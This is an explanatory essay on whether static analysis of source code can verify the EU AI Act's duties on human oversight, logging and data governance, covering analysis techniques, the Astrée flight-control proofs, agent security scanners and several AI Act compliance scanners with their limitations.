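# Can Static Analysis of Source Code Verify Human Oversight and Data Governance in Deployed AI Systems?

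## What the rules require and what static analysis is

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it, usually with an automated tool. Software engineers have long used it to find bugs and security holes. Some developers now also use it to report whether an AI system's code appears to meet legal duties. These duties come mainly from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. For systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, the Act requires that people can oversee them, that they keep logs and that their data is properly governed.

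To verify a requirement, in the strict sense, is to establish that the deployed system meets it, not just to find signs that it might. In this sense, static analysis can verify parts of some of these duties but hardly any duty as a whole. An analyser can prove some properties of a program's design, such as that no route to a certain action skips a certain check. It can also expose failures, such as a logging function that nothing in the program ever calls. But most of the duties also concern the people who oversee the system, the data that went into it and how an organisation runs it from day to day, and source code contains little information about these.

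### Static analysis and the alternatives

A static analyser parses source code into a structure, commonly a tree, that records how the statements fit together, and then analyses that structure. The simplest tools, known as linters, check individual statements for suspicious constructs. Others follow calls and values across a whole program. Engineers can also use formal methods, which are more demanding, to prove mathematically that a program's behaviour matches its specification. Conclusions about the code can cover inputs nobody has tried yet. But the tool works only from the files it is given, which usually don't include server settings, database contents or a model's learned parameters.

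Testing, runtime monitoring and audit use evidence beyond the source code. Suppose a company's payment program must alert a supervisor to every payment above a set threshold. A static analyser can search the code for a path that makes the payment and skips the alert. A tester would make a large payment in a trial copy of the program and check whether the alert arrives. This shows whether the alert works for that payment, but perhaps not for one in another currency. Runtime monitoring compares payments with alerts in the live system. It can reveal that somebody has set the threshold far too high, which the code alone may not show, but only after payments have gone out. An auditor can use all of these results, and can also request records and interview staff to find out who chose the threshold and whether the supervisor opens the alerts.

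### Who owes what under the AI Act

The Act divides its duties by role, and the roles are defined in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's marked-up copy of the regulation. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. One company can be both. A general counsel writing in the National Law Review points out that a firm can see itself only as a buyer of AI and still become a provider by putting its own brand on a system, modifying it substantially or repurposing it for a high-risk use.

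The data duties fall on the provider. On the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which carries the wording as amended in July 2026, they cover the data sets for training a model, for validating it (tuning it and checking it during development) and for testing it before release. The provider must have governance practices for, among other things:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it;
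- labelling, cleaning and other preparation;
- the assumptions about what the data measures;
- the search for biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and the measures against them;
- gaps in the data, and how to fill them.

The data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. If development doesn't involve training a model, these rules apply only to the testing data.

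All of this depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions for use, sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The standard for judging the data is therefore outside the program, and often the data is too. The July amendment also replaced the old paragraph 5, which made an exception allowing the use of sensitive personal data to detect bias, with a new Article 4a. The new article extends that exception to deployers and to AI systems outside the high-risk category.

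The Act separates the ability to record logs from the practice of doing so. The European Commission's *Article 12* text covers the ability, requiring high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The events to record are those relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale and to the deployer's monitoring in use. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk use, someone has to work out which events are relevant.

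Providers must keep automatically generated logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, a law firm's copy of that article. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's own control, and both apply unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

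Human oversight is the hardest of the duties to pin down. The European Commission's *Article 14* page opens with a general rule that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and that its design, including its screens and controls, must make this possible. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the overseers can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

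- understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and notice anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

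Only the last two items describe features a programmer could build more or less directly. The others depend on how the overseer thinks, although a good screen and clear instructions can help.

Under Article 14(3), a provider can use either or both of two types of oversight measure. It can build a measure into the system before the system goes on the market, where technically feasible, or identify a measure that is appropriate for the deployer to carry out. For example, a provider might build in an approval gate, a point in the code where an action waits for a person's decision. It might instead write in the instructions that the deployer's staff must review each result before acting on it, in which case the program may contain no gate. A missing gate therefore does not by itself show a breach. A system with a gate may still not comply, because the measures must also be commensurate with the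 system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. An exception applies in policing, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is considered disproportionate under the law. The two-person rule is about as close as Article 14 comes to a condition that could be written in code, but a program can count two confirmations without establishing that the two people were competent.

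The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must use the system according to its instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though they remain free to organise their own resources for this. Where they control the input data (the data the system receives in use, not its training data), they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think its use presents a risk, they must suspend the use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act makes or assists in decisions about them.

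Under special provisions, banks and other regulated financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by complying with the internal-governance rules of financial services law, and they keep the logs as part of the documentation that this law already requires. An inspector looking for proof of monitoring at a bank may therefore find it in general compliance files. More broadly, a practitioner writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that deployers will have to show evidence of use, monitoring, logging and escalation for each system throughout its lifecycle; very little of that evidence is source code.

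### When the duties apply

None of these five articles applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them and has been in force since 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. The articles were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

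The legislators attributed the delay partly to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards matter to toolmakers because they are supposed to turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into specifications a company can work to. A system already on the market before the date the rules apply to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Breaches of the high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

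Other laws overlap with the oversight duty. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data-protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reported that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforced similar but less specific requirements for human involvement in AI-driven decisions.

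### Five kinds of claim

A claim that a system complies with the AI Act consists of many smaller claims. Some are about the program's source code, and others are about its settings, its behaviour when it runs, the data, or the people and organisations around it.

| Kind of claim | A clause of the Act | What has to be true | Where the evidence mostly lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Article 12(1): the system technically allows automatic logs | The program contains working instructions that record events | Source code |
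| Configuration | Article 26(6): the deployer keeps logs for at least six months | Nobody has set the log store to delete entries sooner | Settings of the deployed system |
| Running behaviour | Article 14(4)(e): a stop procedure brings the system to a safe halt | The live system does halt, and the state it halts in is safe | Tests and records of operation |
| Data | Article 10(3): data sets are relevant and sufficiently representative | The data resembles the people and circumstances the system is for | The data sets and their documentation |
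| People and organisations | Article 26(2): overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Named staff have had the training and can act on their judgement | Personnel records, interviews, observation |

Configuration has its own row because identical code can behave differently under different settings, and the deployer often chooses the settings long after the provider has finished the code. A single requirement can span several rows. For example, overriding the system's output under Article 14(4)(d) requires a function in the program that accepts the override and a user account with permission to call it. The override must then take effect in the live system. The person at the screen also needs enough authority in the organisation to use it, which software settings cannot provide.

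Langer and colleagues sketch a compliance checklist that has the same mixture. It asks whether a stop button exists, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether the overseer has been told about their tendency to overtrust the machine. An assessor can tick all of these quickly, but Langer and colleagues worry that doing so may reveal little about whether the oversight works. They describe an alternative, which is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they catch and correct bad outputs. This gives better evidence, but it is expensive and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. They also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

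Another difficulty is that even a thorough analysis of the code at release provides evidence only about that version, while the Act's high-risk duties apply throughout a system's life. Article 12 refers to the lifetime of the system, and Article 14 to the period in which it is in use. The general counsel in the National Law Review makes the same point, and lists as a common misconception the belief that testing and a software audit before deployment satisfy the Act.

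### A lender's scoring system

Our running example is an imaginary lender that uses a credit-scoring system. A software company developed the system and sells it under its own name, so the company is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. An applicant enters her income, job, address and existing debts in a web form. The system passes these details to a model trained on records of past loans, and the model returns a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. A loan officer sees the application and the score together and clicks to approve or reject. The system logs events as it runs, and the applicant receives a letter after the officer decides.

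## What static analysis can prove about a program

One rule for the lender's system is that no letter goes to an applicant until a loan officer has approved it. How much a tool can establish about this rule depends on its technique, and stronger techniques generally require more work from users.

### From matching text to formal proof

The simplest tools search source code for patterns the user supplies and list the matches. A text search for `send_letter` finds every line with those characters, including comments. A syntax-tree matcher works on the parsed structure of the program, so it can tell a real call from a comment that mentions one. It can also look for combinations, such as a function that calls `send_letter` but not `check_approval`. A clean result shows only that the code contains none of the listed patterns. The tool will miss the function if a programmer named it `dispatch`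 instead, and it may report a false violation if the approval check is in a separate helper function.

Control-flow analysis goes further by examining the order in which a program's steps can run. It uses a control-flow graph, which has an arrow from each step to every step that can come next. The user names a starting point, an action and a check, and the tool either finds a route to the action that avoids the check or reports that there is none. A report of no such route covers every route in the graph, but it is reliable only if the graph is complete. In languages such as Python and JavaScript, a program can choose which function to call while it is running, perhaps by looking up a name in a settings file, and the graph may then lack an arrow for that call.

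Data-flow analysis, also known as taint analysis, traces where marked data can travel. It needs a list of sources, such as the application form, and a list of sinks, such as an outside service. Most tools also take a list of functions that make data safe to pass on. The tool then reports the routes it finds from source to sink. If it reports none, it found no route from a listed source to a listed sink. However, a sink may be missing from the list, or the data may pass through a library whose code the tool doesn't have.

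Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s, calculates with sets of possible values instead of single ones. Suppose the lender's program divides an applicant's debts by her income, and the form accepts any whole number of euros from 0 to 10 million. The analyser carries this entire range through the program and raises an alarm at the division because the range includes zero. If the programmer adds a test so that the division runs only when income is above zero, the range at that point starts at 1 and the alarm disappears. The analyser has then covered all 10 million possible incomes in one pass. In a loop, where a range might grow with every iteration, the analyser substitutes a wider range that is certain to contain all the values, so that the analysis finishes.

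Analysis that covers every possible run of a program loses some precision. Suppose `x` is between 0 and 1, and the program copies it into `y` and sets `z` to `x` minus `y`. Then `z` is always 0. But an analyser that keeps a separate range for each variable has only "0 to 1" for both `x` and `y`, so it calculates that `z` lies between −1 and 1. If the program later divides by `z + 1`, the analyser warns of a division by zero that can't happen. More elaborate analysers also record relations between variables, such as `x` being equal to `y`, but they take more time and memory. If the analyser reports no errors, then none of the errors it checks for can occur in any run, provided the assumptions about the program's inputs and environment hold.

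In a formal proof, an engineer specifies in logic what must be true before a piece of code runs and what must be true afterwards. The engineer usually also has to state what stays true on each pass through a loop. A proof tool then produces either a proof that a machine can check or a list of steps it could not prove. A successful proof shows that the code meets its specification on every permitted input, but not that the specification is right. If the specification requires an approval record but not that the record belongs to the same application, a program that reuses a record from an earlier application will pass.

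Such proofs take a lot of work. Delmas and Souyris, two Airbus engineers, reported in *Astrée* that the company had introduced theorem proving for limited parts of its software, but that proving properties of complete, full-size programs this way did not yet seem within reach of its software engineers.

### Why no tool is always right

An analyser can err by raising a false alarm, which is a warning about something that can't happen, or by missing a real problem. If its stated assumptions are true, a sound analysis never reports that a property holds when it can fail. It therefore misses none of the errors it covers, but it usually raises false alarms.

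Better engineering can reduce both kinds of mistake but can't eliminate them for all programs. In his 1951 doctoral thesis, Henry Gordon Rice proved that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does when it runs rather than how its text looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Undecidable" means that no single procedure can correctly answer yes or no for every program in finite time.

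The lender's rule about letters is a case of this. The proof is by reduction, showing that a perfect checker for the rule would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer that question for every computation. If a program could, a programmer could write another one that runs the prediction on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

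So suppose that somebody has a perfect checker. It takes the text of any program and always answers correctly whether that program can send a letter without approval. Now pick any computation P and any input i, where P sends no letters itself, and write this program:

```
run P on input i
send a letter without approval
```

If P finishes, the program moves on to its second line and breaks the rule. If P runs forever, the program never gets to the second line and no letter goes out. The program therefore breaks the rule exactly when P halts on i. Give its text to the checker, and the answer reveals whether P halts, without anybody having to run it. This would work for every P and every i, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, there can be no such checker. (Strictly, the argument concerns computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number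 of possible states, but the number is far too large for a tool to go through them all.)

The theorem shows that no checker can be right about every program. A tool can still be right about a particular program, and many programs are easy to check. For example, a program with no function that can send anything can't send unapproved letters.

For harder programs, a tool can over-approximate, which means treating every behavior it can't rule out as possible. Given the two-line program above, it would find a path to an unapproved letter and raise an alarm without determining whether P halts. The alarm is false if P runs forever, but a lender is unlikely to want that code in its system anyway.

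The other option is to restrict the language. The type checker in a language such as Java rejects any program if it can't establish that values fit the operations on them, including some programs that would have run without trouble. A company can similarly forbid certain constructions in the parts of its code that matter most. But no tool can accept any program, always finish, miss nothing and never raise a false alarm.

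### Airbus flight-control code

Both methods contributed to one of the best-known successes of static analysis. Astrée is a sound analyser for C programs, based on abstract interpretation. It checks for run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, reading beyond the end of an array or calculating a number too large for its variable. An error of the last kind led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. According to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, its developers' page at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, Astrée proved in November 2003 that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors. The analysis of 132,000 lines of C took 1 hour and 20 minutes on a PC and raised no false alarms. The IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) reports that analysing the control code of the larger A380 took 14 hours and also raised no false alarms.

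The number of false alarms matters because somebody has to investigate each one. In *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, first presented in 2003, Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) estimated that with a false-alarm rate of 5%, people would need several person-years to show by hand that no error was possible in a program of a few hundred thousand lines. So the team designed its analyser, Astrée, for one family of programs. These programs repeat a single loop that reads the inputs, computes, writes the outputs and waits for the next clock tick. They never request extra memory while running, and no function calls itself. The team tuned the analyser on a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, treating every alarm as a probable flaw in the analyser and refining it until the alarms were gone.

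Delmas and Souyris describe using Astrée on another Airbus control program, of about 200,000 lines. The first run raised 467 alarms. The engineers traced some of them to a routine that Astrée analysed too coarsely, and they had no setting to correct this. Astrée's developers added one, which left 327 alarms. Many of these came from a function that looks up values in tables. The engineers instructed Astrée to analyse the function's cases separately, which left 11. At least one of the 11 was genuine. The program checked two input values, then read them again to divide by their sum, and they could have changed to zero between the two reads. The engineers eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero.

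The proof also depended on the engineers, who supplied the range of every input and an upper limit on the number of passes through the main loop, and rewrote or removed some functions that Astrée could not read. If a sensor delivers a value outside its stated range, the proof no longer applies. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to the program may bring back more false alarms than users can remove, in which case the supplier has to adapt the tool.

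The method was harder to extend to less regular software. AstréeA, a successor tool, analyses programs with several parts that run concurrently. After four years of work, it could analyse its whole test case, 1.6 million lines of Airbus software, "albeit with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project page of the French research funding agency ANR. The developers' paper, *AstréeA*, reports around a thousand alarms on the tool's target applications and describes the tool as work in progress. The lender's system, with its web form, database and outside libraries, is even less like a flight controller.

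### What ordinary analysers miss

Most analysers that companies use are not claimed to be sound. The École Normale Supérieure team calls their purpose "static testing", finding the most frequent bugs rather than proving that there are none. A clean report from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a program has no bugs.

Heartbleed, disclosed in 2014, became the standard example of a vulnerability that leading static analysers had missed. A missing length check in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the web, allowed outsiders to read parts of a server's memory. In 2022, Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner tested analysers for C on known vulnerabilities in real software projects and found that the tools missed a large share of them. Combining tools helped, but many still went undetected.

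Recent work has measured how analysers perform on AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or sending a message, and ordinary code carries them out. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) presents a scanner for agents written in Python. The scanner gives findings a starting confidence of 0.90 in functions that a developer has marked as tools for the model, and 0.55 in other functions. Within each function, it traces data from sources, including the model's output, to dangerous operations. If the data passes through a known safety function, the scanner reduces the confidence to a fifth of its value.

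Agent Audit also reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. It can therefore find excessive permissions that don't appear in the program's own code. It sorts its findings by confidence and suppresses those below 0.30, so an empty report can mean that the scanner found something but rated it a probable false alarm. The developers chose its confidence thresholds empirically rather than deriving them from a formal model.

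On a test set of 22 samples with 42 known flaws, Agent Audit found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Semgrep, a widely used general-purpose analyser, found 10, and Bandit, a security checker for Python, found 11, both without false alarms. Ten of the 42 flaws were in Model Context Protocol configurations, which Semgrep did not cover. The published counts for Bandit add up to only 37 flaws, so its exact detection rate is unclear. These results are encouraging, but the test set is small, and the same team built both the test set and the scanner. Agent Audit traces data only within individual functions, and it checks JavaScript and TypeScript only by matching text patterns.

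Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, ran a larger test and separated writing the rules from testing them more strictly. They audited OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer with access to files, commands and stored passwords. They used 446 published security advisories, each describing a flaw that the developers had since fixed. They wrote a set of rules, ClawAudit, from the 229 advisories that appeared before 1 April 2026, then tested the rules once on the 217 later ones. They ran the rules in both Semgrep and CodeQL, an analyser that can also query relations such as which function calls which.

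| Rules in use | Flaws detected, out of 217 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep's own rules | 47 | 21.7% |
| CodeQL's own security rules | 30 | 13.8% |
| Both of these together | 68 | 31.3% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 145 | 66.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 163 | 75.1% |

The general-purpose rules target the operations of conventional web applications, which differ from those of agents. Rules written for agents evidently help, but how much is less certain because the counting was generous. Any finding in a file that the developers later changed to fix the flaw counted as a detection, even if the finding concerned something else. The test set also contained no matching samples of sound code. A set of rules can therefore score well partly by raising many alarms.

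ClawAudit produced 3,473 findings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL on the full OpenClaw code of June 2026, which has 16,433 files. A reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool and judged 3 from each to be correct, a precision of 12%. This estimate is rough because it relies on one reviewer and 50 findings, but it suggests that a company using these rules would spend most of its time dismissing false alarms. The size of the code was also a problem, as 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries did not finish within four hours each.

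Detection rates also varied with the type of flaw. Across all 446 advisories, CodeQL with ClawAudit detected all ten cases of missing authentication, where the code doesn't check who is making a request. It detected only half of the 16 incomplete denylists, which are lists of things the program must refuse. A tool can't detect a missing entry without a separate statement of what the list should contain.

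Zhang and colleagues also conclude that some of the facts an audit needs are "not recoverable from source code alone". What happens when the agent runs may determine whether an outsider controls a web address. It may also determine whether a permission check comes before an action's first effect, which bears directly on human approval. The researchers suggest recording permission decisions, network destinations and similar events in representative runs, and using these records to filter the static findings. They did not study the integrity of audit logs, so their detection rates don't apply to the AI Act's logging duty.

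### Limits of analysis and missing specifications

Blanchet and colleagues point out that a tool can extract the conditions for run-time errors automatically from the source code. Wherever the program divides, the divisor must not be zero, and wherever it reads from an array, the position must exist. Few legal duties can be turned into conditions this way. Astrée therefore didn't need a specification for the particular aircraft, but without one its proof doesn't establish that the software flies the aircraft correctly.

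The lender's rule about letters takes more preparation to check, because someone must first state which functions send letters and what counts as an approval. An analyser can then look for violations. But the AI Act also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system and that its data is "sufficiently representative", and it gives no formula for either.

Undecidability and the lack of a formal specification are separate obstacles. Undecidability limits the analysis of any program, but engineers can work around it by accepting some false alarms or restricting the code. If a duty has no formal specification, even a more powerful analyser has nothing to check. A company can instead choose a narrower condition, for example that every rejected loan application has a record of a decision by a named loan officer, and try to prove that the program meets it. The proof would not show whether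 meeting that condition amounts to effective oversight.

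## Scanners that match code against the AI Act

Several developers have built narrower conditions of this kind into scanners that anyone can download. AIR Blackbox, Drako, Regula and Systima Comply all read a project's source code and report findings about duties in the AI Act. Most of their conditions are code patterns, such as a function name, an imported library or a statement that uses a model's output. How much a scan reveals about a legal duty depends on how well the developer has matched the patterns to that duty.

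### What each scanner looks for

AIR Blackbox began as a scanner for Python code. In *I Scanned 5 Popular Open-Source AI Projects for EU AI Act Compliance*, its developer, Shotwell, lists the patterns it accepts for six articles of the Act. Drako scans programs that contain AI agents. Drako (2026), a documentation site, describes the tool's compliance rules. A web service generated the site automatically in March 2026 and the tool's developer had not claimed it, so it may not match the current tool in every detail.

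| Article | Patterns in AIR Blackbox | Patterns in Drako |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data governance | Input validation, data schemas, handling of personal data | No rule |
| 12, logging | An imported logging library, structured logging, audit trails | One of eight names, such as `audit_log`, `structlog` or `logging.getLogger`, in any Python file |
| 14, human oversight | Approval workflows, permission checks, rate limiting | One of eight names, such as `human_in_the_loop`, `hitl` or `supervisor`; also, approval settings for tools that delete, send or pay |

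The data-governance patterns mostly concern a different kind of data from the kind the Act covers. AIR Blackbox, for example, looks for Pydantic models, which are commonly used in Python to check that incoming data has the right format. In the lender's system, a Pydantic model would reject an application with letters in the income field. Article 10 is about the data used to develop the AI model, in this case the records of past loans. Those records could leave out whole groups of applicants even if every field passed validation.

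Rate limiting, which caps the number of actions a program can take in a given time, is an odd fit for human oversight. The cap could give a person longer to step in, but it works whether or not anyone is watching, and programmers often add one just to protect a server from overload. A related package, *EU AI Act Compliance Scanner*, counts rate limiting towards robustness under Article 15 instead, and checks for review flows, a kill switch and notifications under Article 14. Article 14 doesn't mention rate limiting, so each scanner's developer decides where to count it.

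Even two tools from the same developer can apply different rules. AIR Blackbox has an add-on that lets AI coding assistants run scans. Until version 0.4.0, the add-on always used its own smaller set of rules, even if the user had installed the full scanner, so the same code could get different verdicts from the two. AIR Blackbox now attaches a fingerprint to each result. The fingerprint is calculated from the rules and changes whenever a rule does, so users can tell whether two reports are comparable.

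Drako's logging rule is easy to satisfy, because a project fails it only if none of the accepted names appears in any Python file. A single call to `logging.getLogger`, which many Python programs use for messages such as "server started", is enough to pass, and so is the word `drako`. However, the tool runs no language model when it evaluates code, so the same code gets the same result every time, as Drako's package page states.

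Regula scans code for 419 text patterns across eight groups of programming languages and uses the matches to suggest which of the Act's risk tiers a system belongs to. For Article 14, it has a command that traces flows across files. For Article 12, it lists a command for monitoring running applications, although its developer also states that Regula is not a runtime monitoring system. For Article 10, it mainly offers a bias test on a language model, which includes 1,508 pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. This test provides evidence about the model's behavior, not its source code. It would be of little use to the lender, whose model processes incomes and debts rather than sentences.

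Systima Comply mostly looks for code that could create a duty, rather than for signs that a company has met one. According to Systima's *Show HN* post, which announced the scanner in March 2026, it recognises more than 37 AI frameworks and traces the values they return through the program. It reports four uses of these values:

- a condition that depends on the AI's output;
- saving the output to a database;
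- showing it to users without disclosing that it comes from an AI;
- sending it to another service.

This is a form of data-flow analysis, so it depends less on function names. The severity of a finding depends on the purpose the customer declares for the system. In Systima's example, an `if` statement that uses AI output gets an informational note in a chatbot that routes messages and a critical finding in a credit-scoring system. Some such declaration is unavoidable because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which the code may not reveal. But the rating is only as reliable as the declaration. If a company described its credit-scoring system as customer support, the same `if` statement would get only an informational note.

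### Names and working oversight

Suppose a developer checks the lender's system with a rule that accepts any of Drako's eight names for human oversight. This version of the code passes:

```python
def require_approval(application, score):
    return ask_loan_officer(application, score)

def decide(application):
    score = model.predict(application)
    send_letter(application, approved=score >= 600)
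```

The name `require_approval` is on the list, but nothing in the program calls the function. Every applicant gets a letter based on the score alone. The next version fails the rule:

```python
def decide(application):
    score = model.predict(application)
    decision = wait_for_officer(application, score)
    send_letter(application, approved=decision)
```

Here `wait_for_officer` shows the application and the score to a loan officer and returns only after the officer has decided, so the program sends no letter before then. The rule fails because the programmer picked a name that isn't on the list.

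The developer could add `wait_for_officer` to the list, but a longer list creates more ways to pass without any oversight. The list already includes `supervisor`, which in programs with several AI agents often refers to an agent that directs the others, so the rule could accept a language model as the human overseer.

The unused function is easier to deal with, since many ordinary tools can find functions that nothing calls. Drako does a similar check for security findings, marking a dangerous tool as unreachable if no agent refers to it. But its documented rule for human oversight doesn't include this test and requires only that the name be present.

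A call to a real oversight function can also have no effect. One of Drako's advertised features is `govern()`, a function that puts checks, including human approval, between an agent and its actions. If `govern()` finds no configuration file or access key, it returns the agent unchanged to avoid crashing it. A scanner would detect the call even though no checks were running.

### A scan of five projects

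Shotwell ran AIR Blackbox on the tool's own code and on four popular open-source projects. Browser Use lets an AI agent operate a web browser, and RAGFlow answers questions from a company's documents. LiteLLM gives programs a common way to call different language models. Superlinked is a framework for search and recommendations. The table gives Shotwell's published overall scores and results for the three articles on data, logs and oversight.

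| Project | Overall score | Article 10 | Article 12 | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR Blackbox | 91% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LiteLLM | 48% | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Browser Use | 9.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% | 12.2% |
| RAGFlow | 7.9% | 7.6% | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Superlinked | 2.5% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentage for each article is a share of the project's files. Browser Use scored 0.3% on record-keeping because one of its 362 files had structured audit logging (log entries with fixed fields rather than free text). RAGFlow scored 0.4% because two of 500 files did. For the three lowest-scoring projects, the overall score is roughly the average of the percentages for all six articles. If that is how the scanner calculates it, a project could score 100% only if every file had logging, input validation and human oversight, including a file that only lists currency codes.

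The share of files that contain logging code is the wrong measure of logging. Suppose the lender's system has 200 files and one of them, `audit.py`, writes every log entry. The other files call its `record()` function whenever something important happens. This design is sound because a programmer can correct a fault or add a field in one place. But if the scanner doesn't recognise `record()` as logging, the system scores 0.5%. Merging the other files until the system had 100 in total would double the score, and adding an unused logger to every file would raise it to 100%, but neither change would affect what the system records.

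Article 12 requires that a system can record relevant events, and one file may be enough for that. For Browser Use, that depends on which parts of the program call the file and what it records, and the percentage measures neither. Drako's rule would have the opposite fault, because the whole project passes if the file contains any of the accepted names.

It is also unclear whether the duty falls on the four outside projects, which are components that other companies build into their products. A company that used Browser Use in a high-risk system could use its own code to record the agent's actions, and the scan would not include that code. Shotwell acknowledges that a low score doesn't make a project bad and that the projects' developers weren't writing for the AI Act. He still calls Browser Use's result a gap that regulators will notice, but one file in 362 is not enough evidence for that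 claim.

AIR Blackbox's own 91% appears to be a share of checks passed rather than of files, since Shotwell attributes the missing 9% to checks that need a live deployment, such as error rates in real traffic. If so, it can't be compared with Browser Use's 9.4%. The same developer wrote both the scanner and the code it scanned, so he naturally used the patterns he considers good evidence. According to AIR Blackbox's package page, an earlier version of the scanner looked specifically for AIR Blackbox's own components, such as ConsentGate for oversight and DataVault for data governance.

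### The case for scanning

The developers' best argument is that scans are cheap and fast. AIR Blackbox is free, runs on the user's own computer and takes minutes. Its developer contrasts this with checklists that take weeks and commercial services that cost thousands of dollars a month. Systima reports scanning a widely used chatbot project in about eight seconds. Scanners can also run automatically whenever a programmer proposes a change, and Drako can be set to block a release that has critical findings.

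Because scans cost so little, even a crude rule can be worthwhile as an early warning. If a scan of the lender's system finds no logging in any file, a programmer can check the same day whether another component keeps the logs. If none does, the company has found a serious gap while it is still cheap to fix. Failures are more useful results than passes, provided there aren't too many, because a false failure leads to a short investigation, whereas a false pass may mean that nobody investigates.

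Regula is unusual among the four in publishing an error rate. In a test on 50 randomly selected Python AI projects, reviewers judged 83.5% of 115 findings to be correct. The figure was 33% for the high-risk category, which would include credit scoring, but that category had only six findings, a sample Regula describes as too small to measure. All six findings in TypeScript code were wrong. These percentages cover only the findings Regula reported, so they don't show how many problems it missed.

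The developers also state that a scan is not a legal finding. Shotwell calls AIR Blackbox a linter and leaves legal compliance to lawyers. Drako's documentation includes a notice that it is not legal advice. Regula's developer calls its findings "indicators, not legal determinations". For duties that can't be verified from code, such as risk management, quality management and assessing the effect on fundamental rights, Regula gives the company a questionnaire. The answers are self-reported, but at least the tool doesn't infer them from code.

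Some of the output seems inconsistent with these disclaimers. AIR Blackbox promises "audit-ready evidence". Drako produces a file for auditors and regulators that gives each article a plain PASS or FAIL, and offers a template for reaching a "compliant baseline". A manager who sees only "Article 14: PASS" cannot tell that the result may depend on one function name.

The legal information in the tools also needs checking. AIR Blackbox and Drako both give August 2026 as the start of the duties for high-risk systems, a date the EU has since postponed. Drako puts the maximum fine at €30 million or 6% of turnover on one page and at the correct €15 million or 3% on another.

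### Checkers that read answers instead of code

Many other products described as AI Act compliance checkers don't examine code. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) covered 12 of them. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, one scored AI models on benchmark tests, and one compared a model's documentation with a checklist. None of the 12 read source code, so the results don't show how well AIR Blackbox or its rivals work.

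The researchers wrote six scenarios, including a system that screens CVs and an email spam filter, and entered each one into all eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 were not instructions that a user could carry out.

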